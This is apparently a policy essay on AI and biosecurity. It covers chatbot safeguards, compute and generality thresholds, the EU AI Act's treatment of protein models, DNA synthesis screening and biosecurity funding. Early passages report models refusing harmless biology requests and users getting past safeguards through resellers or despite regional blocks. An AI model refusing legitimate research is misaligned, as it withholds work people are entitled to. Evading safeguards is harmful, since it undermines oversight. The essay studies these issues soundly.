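The companies report how often their safeguards intervene, but this is only a rough measure of the harm to legitimate users. A refusal may delay a student by a minute and a vaccine team by a week, or not delay the team at all if a weaker model can do the job. Refusal rates also differ between models. In Reflection AI's comparison, Beam responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of 144 harmless biology requests, and the other models to between 97.7 and 100 percent. A scientist frustrated by refusals can therefore easily switch to a model that refuses less. If that model runs on the scientist's own computers, providers can no longer observe this legitimate use, which makes monitoring less informative for everyone.

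Safeguards should probably be less strict where an open-weight model already gives the same help. In those cases, a refusal mainly stops people who don't know about the open model or can't run it. That has some value against novices, but it hinders researchers as much as refusing help that isn't available elsewhere. The case for strictness is stronger for abilities that only the newest closed models have.

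### Whether a few months are worth having

Kapoor and Narayanan object that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation may gain only a few months. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones roughly support this. Aum Shinrikyo pursued its weapons for years, and a similarly patient group would lose little by waiting three months for a downloadable model.

Defenders of safeguards reply that those months give society time to prepare. Three months is short even for a measure already under way, since the American screening policy of November 2026 takes 340 days to come fully into force. Officials could still use the time to warn DNA suppliers about a new kind of design or to bring forward an existing deadline.

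The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones also recurs with each generation. If tests show that a new closed model can help with novel weapons, governments can assume that an open-weight model will be able to do the same before long, and they can plan for a rough date. The test result is therefore useful even if the safeguard itself soon becomes irrelevant. This is a reason to require developers to test their models and report the results to governments promptly. It is a weaker reason for strict refusals, since governments can get the warning without them.

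The time that safeguards gain is also more useful if defenders can use the new model while attackers cannot. At present, most professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their work, so they rely on a weaker model for much of that time. Verified access would let vaccine developers and screening companies use the stronger one. A legislator who accepts the argument for delaying attackers should therefore care about how quickly legitimate researchers get access, as well as how reliably the model refuses everyone else.

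### Four kinds of actor

A novice who might misuse biology lacks knowledge, skill and equipment, while a state may lack none of these. The table gives the likely effect of each kind of measure and marks whether each entry rests on evidence or judgement.

| Actor | Model safeguards | Material controls | What is likely to affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | Can withhold useful help with planning (evidence, from computer-based tests). Withholding help at the bench makes a small or uncertain difference (evidence, from 2025 models) | Likely to stop an order if the supplier checks customers properly (judgement) | Both |
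| Trained individual | Can push the person towards weaker models (evidence, from one of Anthropic's cases). Unlikely to stop someone who can run a downloaded model (judgement) | Weaker if the person has a real laboratory and a plausible purpose (judgement) | Both, but only partly |
| Organised group | May delay access to the best models (judgement). A reseller restored access within days of a ban (evidence, from scientists) | Knowledgeable buyers got test orders past most suppliers (evidence, from before the 2026 policy). Certified screening should do better (judgement) | Mainly material controls |
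| State | Researchers on state-supported projects used Claude despite regional blocks (evidence). A state can also run or train its own models (judgement) | A state can hold pathogens and make DNA in its own laboratories (judgement) | Neither, except as a delay |

The novice row has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In the 2026 experiment with computer-based tasks, chatbots made novices about four times as accurate, and most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Developers have since tightened some safeguards, as the launch of Fable 5 shows.

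Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to gain more than lone individuals from the same advice, because a group can pool skills and equipment to act on it. Model safeguards may therefore be weakest against the actors who would gain most from the withheld help. Even a small improvement to a large state programme could do great harm, but the relevant tools against states are mostly diplomatic, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

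The row for trained individuals has the least evidence behind it and may matter most for policy. A chatbot seems most useful to such people because they know enough to judge its answers but may not have colleagues to ask. The Hong trial excluded people with that much laboratory experience, and Reflection AI recruited only people without scientific training. A trial that gave biology graduates a current model, some with its safeguards on and others with them off, would measure how much the model helps and how much of that help its safeguards withhold.

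## Can a rule define its target without going out of date?

Any law on models or materials has to specify which ones it covers, and that definition may stop fitting as technology changes. Hildebrandt and Tielemans wrote that one goal of technology-neutral law is to keep laws from going out of date as quickly. Technology neutrality seems natural in biology, since a dangerous virus stays dangerous whatever tools people use to make it. Governments have tested something close to this idea since the 1980s. American officials meant their policy on genetically modified organisms to regulate the product rather than the process, while EU law applies to such organisms because of the technique used to make them. Both sets of rules mainly concern accidental harm, and the companies they cover mostly want to comply, so they are weak evidence about stopping attackers, though better evidence about how definitions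 age.

### Regulating the product

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) set out the White House's position on whether a new technique needs new laws, a question that now arises about AI. A working group had concluded that existing laws were adequate for most products. Those laws covered products according to their use, such as food, drugs or pesticides, so an agency could treat similar products alike however companies had made them. The group also thought a single law on genetic engineering would be unworkable, because the technique was used in products that several agencies regulated. In a statement in the Federal Register (1992), the White House told agencies to base oversight on the risk of releasing an organism, not on the process used to modify it.

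From the start, the framework had exceptions that depended partly on the method used to make an organism. The Environmental Protection Agency would review microorganisms that deliberately combined genetic material from dissimilar sources. The Department of Agriculture would require permits for engineered organisms that contained genetic material from a plant pest.

The agriculture department's 1987 rule has become outdated. It covers an engineered organism if a plant pest supplied the genes, received them or was used to transfer them, or if officials have reason to believe that the organism is itself a plant pest. A developer who can make the same change without plant-pest material may therefore fall outside the rule. The department had amended the rule six times by 2005. In 2020 it adopted a complete revision based on the organism's properties instead of the method used to make it. A federal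 court struck down the revision in December 2024 for violating the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, and the older version took effect again.

In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the department acknowledged that its regulations "do not take clear notice of substantial advances in biotechnology since the late 1980s". It also reported that decades of experience had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microorganisms, and asked the public whether to keep treating them differently from conventional ones. The American principle has lasted forty years, longer than one of the main triggers that officials used to apply it. A court ruling, rather than advances in biology, ended the better trigger after only about four years.

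### Regulating the technique

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms requires developers to assess risks, obtain authorisation and label their products. Legislators exempted some forms of mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without inserting foreign DNA. Breeders had been making such changes with chemicals and radiation for decades. Gene editing later let scientists make them at chosen points in the genome, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered them.

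A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight other associations brought a case that reached the EU's highest court in 2018. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the exemption covers only techniques with a history of conventional use and a long safety record. The judges reasoned that gene editing could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties far faster than the older methods, so exempting it would undermine the directive's purpose. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes a plant scientist, Professor Jansson, as saying that his cabbage was now a GMO, though it had not been one the day before.

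The cabbage is a good argument against technique-based law, but the directive covered a technique that its drafters had not foreseen, which is what legislators usually hope for, so it had not simply become obsolete. It covered too many new techniques and, as Wang and colleagues observed about chemicals and radiation, too few old ones. A legislator worried about biological weapons might prefer a law that covers too much at first, though honest researchers would bear the burden until someone amended it.

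In this case the amendment took most of a decade. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, saying that science had outpaced the existing framework, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. They entered into force in July 2026, but gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until the new ones apply in July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

The new regulation sorts plants into two categories. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Regulators will treat these much like conventional crops, while category 2 plants will need consent or authorisation. The Fresh Produce Consortium, a British trade body, describes this in *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) as a shift in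 focus from the production method to the final plant.

Europe has moved towards regulating the product in how it sorts plants, but its regulation still uses the technique to decide which plants it covers. It applies only to plants that breeders produce by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which adds genes from a plant that could have crossed with the crop. A breeder who invents another technique in 2030 will have to establish whether it counts as either.

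### Why regulators count computations

The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models above a compute threshold. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³. In a 2024 essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball considered the reporting requirement the order's most consequential provision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a decision that the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes as part of a largely hands-off approach to AI. The biological threshold had lasted about 15 months, too short a time for technology to make it obsolete.

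The threshold already missed most biological models. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, give the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein structures. Its developers trained it on eight Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. Even if each chip had run constantly at its advertised peak of about 125 trillion operations a second, training would have used roughly 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, about a fortieth of the threshold.

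A lower threshold would have covered more dangerous models but also many more harmless ones, because computation measures how much a model was trained, not what it learned. A large model trained on crop proteins could exceed the threshold, while a small one trained on rare data about what makes viruses deadly could fall below it. NTI explains that specialised tools need less computation because their tasks and training data are narrower, and suggests that policymakers also consider the amount and kind of data. Retraining is another problem, because researchers who add viral data to an existing model, as some did with Evo 2, need far less computation than its original developers.

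Progress in AI makes any fixed computation threshold less accurate. Ball asked whether a design improvement that saved 10 percent of the computation should lower the threshold by 10 percent, and what a regulator should do if the improvement worked only for some models. Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, making the threshold too low because ordinary models begin to exceed it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call computation "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. The Commission used it anyway because it thought listing every capability that would make a model general-purpose was not feasible, and it wanted a test that developers, especially small ones, could apply easily. Computation combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure. Developers can estimate that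 figure without much trouble, and they can do so before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

Moulange and colleagues add that, for language models, more computation has gone with better performance and a high threshold spares developers with few resources. Ball saw the thresholds as an attempt to make AI "legible" to government, a term from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how states simplify reality so that they can act on it. Ball did not find this simplification especially useful. In biology he was largely right, because the link between computation and danger is weakest there. A threshold can still help decide which developers must test their models first, as long as officials do not treat every model below it as safe.

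Choosing a numerical threshold is also a policy decision. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft suggested 10²² operations as the mark of a general-purpose model and that the Commission later raised this to 10²³. The Commission explained that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and non-profit researchers, and so did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. But academic groups build many of the most useful models in biology, so this reasoning may suit chatbots better than biological models.

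### Whether a protein model is "general-purpose"

The AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply only to models that count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The main test case for this definition is ESM3, the protein model whose developer removed hazardous sequences from the training data. Given partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 predicts the rest.

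Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, proposes two ways to bring such models within the Act. The first is to treat protein sequences as a language, since the criterion does not specify human language and ESM3 combines amino acids into meaningful sequences somewhat as a chatbot combines words. The second relies on an exception in the guidelines, under which a model that fails the usual test still counts if it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. Hopkins argues that ESM3 does so within biology, and that biological models become even more versatile when scientists feed the output of one into another.

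The Commission's explanation makes the first route difficult. The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and found that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include one trained with 10²⁴ operations to model weather patterns or physical systems. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find that this example closely matches ESM3's profile. They want the Act to cover such models but conclude that it does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

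The second route is more promising, because the Act never defines "significant generality". One of its recitals, the explanatory statements before the legal text, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and broad training should qualify, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. But Hopkins's point about combining models is too broad, because software can pass almost any specialised model's output to another program. By the same argument, a weather model would count as general-purpose.

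Qureshi and colleagues also point out that the Act mentions biological sequences in its criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk. This suggests that legislators had biology in mind, but it does not show that they meant to include models that handle only biological sequences, because a chatbot that also handles DNA sequences would fit the criterion too.

The amount of computation is also uncertain for the version of ESM3 that matters most, the smallest, which anyone can download. Hopkins gives about 10²⁴ operations for the largest version, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, where a safety filter applies. Qureshi and colleagues give nearly the same figure for the smallest, which seems too high. A common rule of thumb estimates computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the small units of data a model processes.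 For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for one pass through the data. If that is closer to the truth, treating protein sequences as language would bring in the filtered version but leave out the downloadable one.

Qureshi and colleagues describe four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly, declare ESM3 to be such a model and designate it as posing systemic risk. The Act allows designation below the 10²⁵ threshold.
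- It could revise its guidelines to drop the language requirement or accept generality within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine the first two, which the Commission could do without new legislation. Hopkins also wants new guidance, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and would miss models that nobody brought to the regulator's attention. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer could challenge a definition that stretched "general-purpose" to cover a model that only designs proteins.

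An amendment would take longer but would correct the underlying mistake. Generality is a reasonable sign of danger in a chatbot, but a model can become more dangerous by specializing in pathogens, and specializing makes it less likely to count under the present definition. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the criterion as 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, audio or images at the end of July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

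### Lists, lengths and functions

Technology-neutral rules also need triggers, and a list of agents is the easiest to follow. A laboratory usually knows whether it has a listed pathogen, and an inspector can check. But a list, like a DNA screener's database, leaves out dangers that nobody has recognised yet. The select agent rules help by covering modified versions too, but this raises the question of how much a designer can change a virus before it stops being a version of the original. A design with no close natural relative would not be on the list.

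Lists of controlled exports have a similar gap. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the EU's export controls cover certain biotechnology items but do not list biological AI models. American export rules did not single out AI, but when Moulange and colleagues examined them in 2023, a developer could not tell how they applied to a biological model. The Commerce Department exempted most software posted publicly online, while the State Department had no such exemption for information on the internet. The rules also exempted "fundamental research" without defining it clearly.

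The 50-nucleotide limit in the American screening policy resembles a compute threshold. Anyone can check it, but nothing in biology changes between 49 nucleotides and 50. A sensible limit depends on what screening software can recognise without too many false alarms, so officials will have to revisit it as the software improves. A badly set limit is easier to correct than a badly set compute threshold, because a new limit applies to the next order, while a model already published below the old threshold stays public.

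A standard based on function avoids arbitrary numbers and names. Moulange and colleagues suggested that American policy on "experiments of concern" could be a model for a technology-neutral definition. These experiments include any that change the range of hosts an agent can infect. The US research policy of July 2026 similarly covers work that might help an agent spread or resist treatment. Those outcomes will still be dangerous in 2050, whatever methods scientists use by then.

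Rules that describe functions are hard to apply because a reviewer has to predict an experiment's outcome before it is done. Two qualified people may disagree, and the researcher who knows the project best has an interest in judging it harmless. Tests on harmless relatives of a dangerous agent are of limited help, because the same change may behave differently in the agent itself. Moulange and colleagues noted in 2023 that the American policies were contested and under revision, so describing functions had not removed the need to rewrite them.

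If reviewers come to rely on AI to predict what a sequence does, a technology-neutral standard could depend on the same kind of model that an AI-specific rule would regulate. The standard's wording could stay the same, but the tests used to apply it would need regular replacement.

An AI-specific rule can also define its target by function. California's SB 53 defines part of its target as expert-level assistance with a biological weapon, a phrase that could remain useful however developers build their models. The statute's compute threshold is more likely to become outdated. Technology neutrality alone therefore doesn't make a definition last. Definitions that describe the harm tend to last longest but are also the hardest to apply.

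| Trigger | Example | How easy it is to check | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | EU law on modified organisms | Easy if the developer keeps honest records | New techniques produce the same organisms as old ones |
| Named agent | Select Agent Program | Easy | New designs are not on the list |
| Length of sequence | US screening policy | Easy | Screening software improves |
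| Computation | 2023 executive order | Easy for the developer, harder for outsiders | Better methods need less, and cheaper chips make large amounts ordinary |
| Generality | EU AI Act | Disputed for biological models | Specialised models become dangerous without becoming general |
| Function | US research policy, July 2026 | Hard before the experiment | The wording lasts, but the tests need replacing |

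How quickly a trigger can be revised may matter more than which trigger the law uses. The Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models tenfold in about three months, between the consultation and the final guidelines. EU legislators took almost eight years after the 2018 ruling to adopt new rules on gene editing. This difference supports Bennett Moses's advice to leave technical details to an expert agency. The agency still needs secure legal authority, as the US Department of Agriculture found when a court struck down its 2020 rule.

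### The "if-then" approach

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggested a trigger that officials would expect to revise. Their 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, recommends that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) continuously monitor biological data and AI capabilities, and begin a particular assessment when a named development occurs. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, quotes this recommendation.

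Some of the conditions concern data. If scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that property. If good data connecting viral family trees with the spread of outbreaks become available, officials should look for new models of transmissibility. Others concern the models. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of its use in weapons.

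The data conditions are based on the idea that a developer cannot train a capable biological model without suitable data, so the data should give early warning. They would draw attention to a small model trained on the right data, which a compute threshold could miss. They also avoid restricting research because of abilities that no model has yet. But officials may not learn of a private data set, and they still have to decide what counts as a "clear" link or "robust" data. Because the conditions are a list, they also cover only developments that somebody foresaw.

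One condition may already be nearly met. The Academies judged in 2025 that designing new self-replicating pathogens was far beyond AI's abilities. The AI-designed viruses that Pannu described to Congress later that year infect only bacteria, but they are new and replicate. Whether they meet the condition depends on the word "predictably", which the recommendation does not define. A useful version would state how often the designs must work, for which kinds of virus, and who decides.

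The recommendation also imposes no duty on developers or scientists. It only calls on officials to evaluate, assess and watch, so strictly it is neither a technology-neutral nor an AI-specific rule. A legislature could make it either one, depending on the duty it added. A restriction on sharing dangerous data would bind scientists whether or not they used AI, while a requirement to test a model before release would bind its developer. The data conditions are already neutral in part, since they concern advances in biology, but the assessments that follow are mostly about AI.

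A legislature could make the conditions fully neutral by referring to any method that reliably designs a working virus. It would lose little, because officials would still be testing AI models if AI turned out to be the method that worked, and the rule would also cover any other method that worked first.

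## Does attention to AI draw effort from other biosecurity work?

Officials who have to keep revising a rule need expert help, and few people know both biology and AI well. Some critics argue that concern about AI already takes money, staff, legislative time or public attention that would reduce more risk if spent on laboratory oversight, DNA screening, disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital readiness.

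This argument holds only if work on AI displaces other biosecurity work instead of adding to the total, and if the displaced work would have prevented more harm. Critics mostly argue for the second claim and take the first for granted. The opposite view is that fear of AI has helped advance older proposals. DNA screening, a technology-neutral measure, is the best example because it gained legal weight through a presidential order on AI.

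### The critics

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni asks how much the US government should spend on the "remote chance" of an AI-aided attack when a future pandemic is much more likely. He would rather invest in "broad and standardized laboratory biosecurity measures instead of fretting over AI models". He doubts that a lone attacker would choose such a difficult weapon when guns are easy to buy, or that a state weapons programme would need a chatbot. He also thinks intelligence agencies could act against the people behind a threat more easily than regulators could write rules for AI data centres.

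Mauroni gives no probabilities or budget figures, so his essay cannot show that the present balance is wrong. Preparing for an unlikely event can still be worth funding if the event could kill enough people. His alternatives also compete with one another for money, since funds spent on intelligence work cannot be used to prepare hospitals.

Mauroni also discusses a narrower complaint from Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. They think AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and too little on states, organised groups, chemical weapons and agents that do not spread from person to person. They want separate safety tests for these threats. That would mean more work on AI, so their complaint is not an argument for moving effort away from it.

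Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests why public attention might be skewed. The people who understand the risks best mostly work in laboratories and government and don't write about them publicly, leaving advocacy groups to do so. Those groups have incentives to emphasize worst cases. This is plausible, but groups that campaign for DNA screening or vaccines have similar incentives.

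In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), Junaid Nabi makes nearly the opposite argument, that spending on natural pandemics crowds out defences against deliberate attacks, especially those that use AI. He wants more money for monitoring DNA orders, tracking unusual equipment purchases, tracing a biological agent to its source and testing AI models. Most of these measures are technology-neutral. Nabi and Mauroni therefore disagree mainly about how to divide money between natural and deliberate threats, which is a separate question from whether to choose AI rules or biology rules.

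### American screening policy before and after the AI order

The main ideas in American screening policy are much older than chatbots. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter, using an invented company name, bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome for delivery to a London house. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory screening standards and said federally funded scientists should buy only from suppliers that met them.

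According to Epstein and colleagues, a working group of federal agencies preferred voluntary guidelines to a statute because the government could update them more easily and would not need to build a regulatory system. The guidelines, which the health department issued in 2010, asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check their customers and to compare orders with lists of agents already controlled by law. In 2015, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers complied, and pointed out that a funding condition would give suppliers a stronger reason to comply.

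The White House science office began revising the 2010 guidance in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The health department held several meetings, and then the work lapsed until August 2020, when it resumed with a request for public comments. An April 2022 draft extended the guidance to RNA, buyers and makers of synthesis machines, and reduced the minimum length of sequence that suppliers should be able to detect from 200 nucleotides to 50. The department published the final version in October 2023. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a new version was needed because rapid technological advances, such as the ability to reconstruct an agent from several fragments, had left the 2010 guidance outdated.

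Later that month President Biden signed the executive order on AI. It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and required funding agencies to make their grantees use suppliers that followed it. The government thus adopted a funding condition almost 17 years after the advisory board had recommended one. The White House published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September, and the requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

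By then President Trump had revoked the AI order. Biden had also told NIST to write technical specifications for screening and the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways to stress-test it, but neither agency had finished. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the requirements were due to start, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It called for a new framework by August and, by November, a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research.

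Both deadlines passed. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the May order had rescinded the 2024 framework, but on its website ASPR said only that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers thought the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied, while others believed the framework had already replaced it. The framework's replacement arrived in November 2026, 15 months late by NTI's count.

### What caused the change

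The draft of the 2023 guidance came out seven months before ChatGPT and already contained the main changes, so worry about chatbots did not produce the guidance. But the funding condition came when it did because of the AI order, after advocates had failed to secure one for almost two decades. This is the best evidence that concern about AI can help technology-neutral rules.

Nobody can know whether the condition would have come anyway. COVID-19 had made biological threats more prominent, and many suppliers wanted common rules. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, California passed a law requiring its state university system to write guidance on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers with safeguards, so at least one state could pass such a rule without widespread concern about chatbots. A similar bill in Maryland had failed the year before, after a technology trade group argued that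 the matter belonged to the federal government.

Ishan Mehta and Melissa Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. They attribute the increase to AI as well as COVID-19, demonstrations that scientists could rebuild pathogens, and intelligence reports of foreign weapons programmes. Their count somewhat exaggerates the increase because it includes letters, strategies and a press release, and leaves out the 2020 request for comments and the draft and final versions of the revised guidance. Only four of the 18 documents have AI in their titles, though others, such as the 2024 framework, came from the executive order on AI.

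The list does include one legislator who moved from AI to screening. In October 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to officials about the biosecurity risks of AI. Nine months later she and Senator Ed Markey sponsored the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill on DNA suppliers. Her concern about AI seems to have led to work on a control on materials, or at least did not prevent it.

Including screening in an AI order also made a technology-neutral rule vulnerable to a dispute about AI. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the legal basis for NIST's and Homeland Security's unfinished work, and Mehta and Hopkins note that the revocation put the framework's standing in doubt. However, the current screening policy is based on the May 2025 order, which was about biological research, and Trump's July 2025 AI plan also kept screening as a priority.

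The 15-month delay is poor evidence for either side. Officials who would otherwise have finished the policy might have been working on AI instead, but cuts at the health department are at least as likely a cause. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to the department's staff and budget stalled important biosecurity work.

The EU and New Zealand put mandatory screening into proposed biotechnology laws. New Zealand's bill has since stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, so advocates who avoid AI politics this way may run into other disputes.

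### The money

If AI were taking a large share of the federal biosecurity budget, the figures below should show it. Most of them come from Nabi, but the figure for H.R. 3029, the bill on NIST's screening standards, comes from a copy of its text on congress.wiki.

| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness across federal health agencies | About $20 billion | Allocated for fiscal year 2024 |
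| Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme | $735 million | Funded |
| Genetic surveillance of pathogens | More than $500 million | Funded |
| NIST's AI safety branches, including CAISI | At least $8–10 million a year | Recommended by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| NIST's work on DNA screening | $5 million a year, 2026–2030 | Proposed in H.R. 3029 |

The last two amounts add up to about $15 million a year. Giving that sum to pandemic preparedness instead would have raised its 2024 budget by less than 0.1 percent. AI companies spend their own money on testing models and would be unlikely to give it to hospitals if governments stopped asking for tests. On these figures, the claim that AI is taking money from vaccines and surveillance is weak, at least for federal spending.

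CAISI, the government's AI testing office, was also short of money, and Nabi reports a proposed cut of 35 percent for fiscal year 2026. If the government were moving funds from biology to AI, CAISI should have been growing while the health department shrank. Proposed or actual cuts to both look more like a general reduction than a transfer.

NIST's new screening duties have no assured funding either. The $5 million in H.R. 3029 would come out of money that Congress authorises for NIST's laboratories in general, so other NIST work could lose funding. Congress would also have to appropriate the money in a separate law.

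Legislative time is scarce too. In *It's time to take bioweapons seriously* (2026), Greg Burel, a former director of the national stockpile, urges Congress to reauthorise the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and to fund the agencies that develop and stockpile medicines. Congress has not passed a broad AI law in its place, though AI might still have pushed it down the agenda. Mehta and Hopkins note that Congress has been enacting fewer bills than ever, so a rival bill is only one possible reason why a particular measure fails.

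### The people

Losing staff is a more serious concern because the field is so small. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, one of the think tanks behind the June open letter, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security and calls for five times as many. If five of the current staff left to test AI models, the field would lose more than a tenth of its workforce.

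Monrad and colleagues describe that essay as their own work, and in November 2026 they still knew of nobody working full-time on benchtop synthesizers. Sentinel Bio funds such work, so it has an interest in showing that the field is short of people, and it does not explain how it counted them. Still, one of its own hires illustrates the shortage. It hired Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building a free screening tool, to run its DNA programme. The field may have to fill one post by taking one of its few experts from another.

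The IFP essay also argues that AI-designed sequences that evade screening distract researchers because the problem is technically interesting. Many suppliers do not screen at all, so an attacker does not need AI to evade them. IFP would therefore get more suppliers to screen before improving the software. By November, Monrad and colleagues had put more weight on the AI problem. They reported that AI agents had made many current screening methods potentially inadequate, and said they were supporting better algorithms in response. They may have been right to change course, since the technology had changed in those five months, but still nobody was working full-time on the older problem of benchtop machines.

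The harm from such a shift depends on how protection grows as more suppliers screen. In a model that IFP describes, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent adds almost no protection, and protection improves rapidly only after the share passes 50 to 60 percent. Losing a few campaigners could matter a great deal if it kept the share just below that level. The model assumes that attackers can't easily tell which suppliers screen, so the real threshold may be higher.

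Concern about AI can also bring people into biosecurity. IFP published its essay in a collection of projects to prepare the world for advanced AI, where readers interested in AI could find its plan for DNA suppliers. The 2023 AI order led NIST to work with a consortium of engineering biologists on how to verify screening. Some of this effort would probably not have gone to biosecurity at all without that concern.

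AI tools may even reduce the need for staff. Customer checks are still the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, against $14.04 with a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on the 2010 guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group did much less to understand customers' intentions than to identify dangerous sequences. He wants people to give AI's uses in biosecurity at least as much attention as its threats.

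### Reedley and Las Vegas

An illegal laboratory discovered in a warehouse in Reedley, California, and made public in 2023, shows what oversight can miss when AI has no apparent part in the problem. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) connects the case with infectious pathogens and fraud over COVID-19 tests. A court convicted Jia Bei Zhu of operating the laboratory, but a motion for a new trial delayed the sentencing in August 2026. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another delay in October. State health officials were still removing the last materials in November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

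In 2026 federal agents found another illegal laboratory near Las Vegas. Mehta and Hopkins say that it was run by Chinese nationals and that its discovery prompted calls for tighter biosecurity measures, especially for DNA suppliers from China. Those measures would help only if such a laboratory depended on synthetic DNA, and one that already holds natural pathogens may not.

A chatbot safeguard would probably have made no difference in either case. Most of the biological rules would not have covered these laboratories either, since the 2026 policies apply mainly through federal funding and the Select Agent Program regulates only listed agents.

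The most relevant reform would be a general requirement for private laboratories that work with dangerous organisms to register and accept inspections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a law on high-risk research that comes close to this. Someone willing to run an illegal laboratory might ignore this requirement too, so officials would also need ways to find unregistered laboratories. Suppliers of pathogens and equipment could check whether customers are registered, and local inspectors could report unexplained laboratories. Monrad and colleagues' new programme on live pathogens and other materials may help with supplier checks.

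The Reedley case involved fraud over medical tests, not an attempt to spread disease, so it is better evidence of weak laboratory oversight than of deliberate misuse. The two cases support spending more on that oversight. They would support the claim that AI draws effort from other biosecurity work only if officials had neglected oversight because of AI, and the gap in oversight of privately funded laboratories is much older than the present concern about AI.

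### Data that would settle the question

Governments and foundations could publish what they spend each year on each kind of biosecurity work and where the money comes from. If a foundation's grants for AI testing rose while its grants for laboratory oversight fell, that would suggest displacement. If donors who had funded only AI safety began paying for DNA screening, total biosecurity funding would have grown. Surveys of staff could record what people did before their present jobs and what they would be doing otherwise.

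Researchers should also compare screening with proposals that have a weaker connection to AI. Screening is unusually likely to benefit from attention to AI, because AI companies can easily explain why their products make it more urgent. Hospital readiness and the registration of private laboratories may have gained nothing from that attention. If support for screening rose while support for these other measures stagnated, concern about AI might be shifting effort from one kind of technology-neutral work to another, a possibility that neither the critics nor their opponents usually consider.

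Even perfect records of money and staff would not settle the claim about harm. IFP cites British research estimating that mandatory DNA screening would prevent £3.50 in losses for every £1 spent. To rank the options, a government would need similar estimates for model safeguards, vaccines and laboratory inspections, all based on the same assumptions about how likely an attack is. Mauroni and Nabi disagree about that likelihood, so they could accept the same budget figures and still want to spend the money differently.
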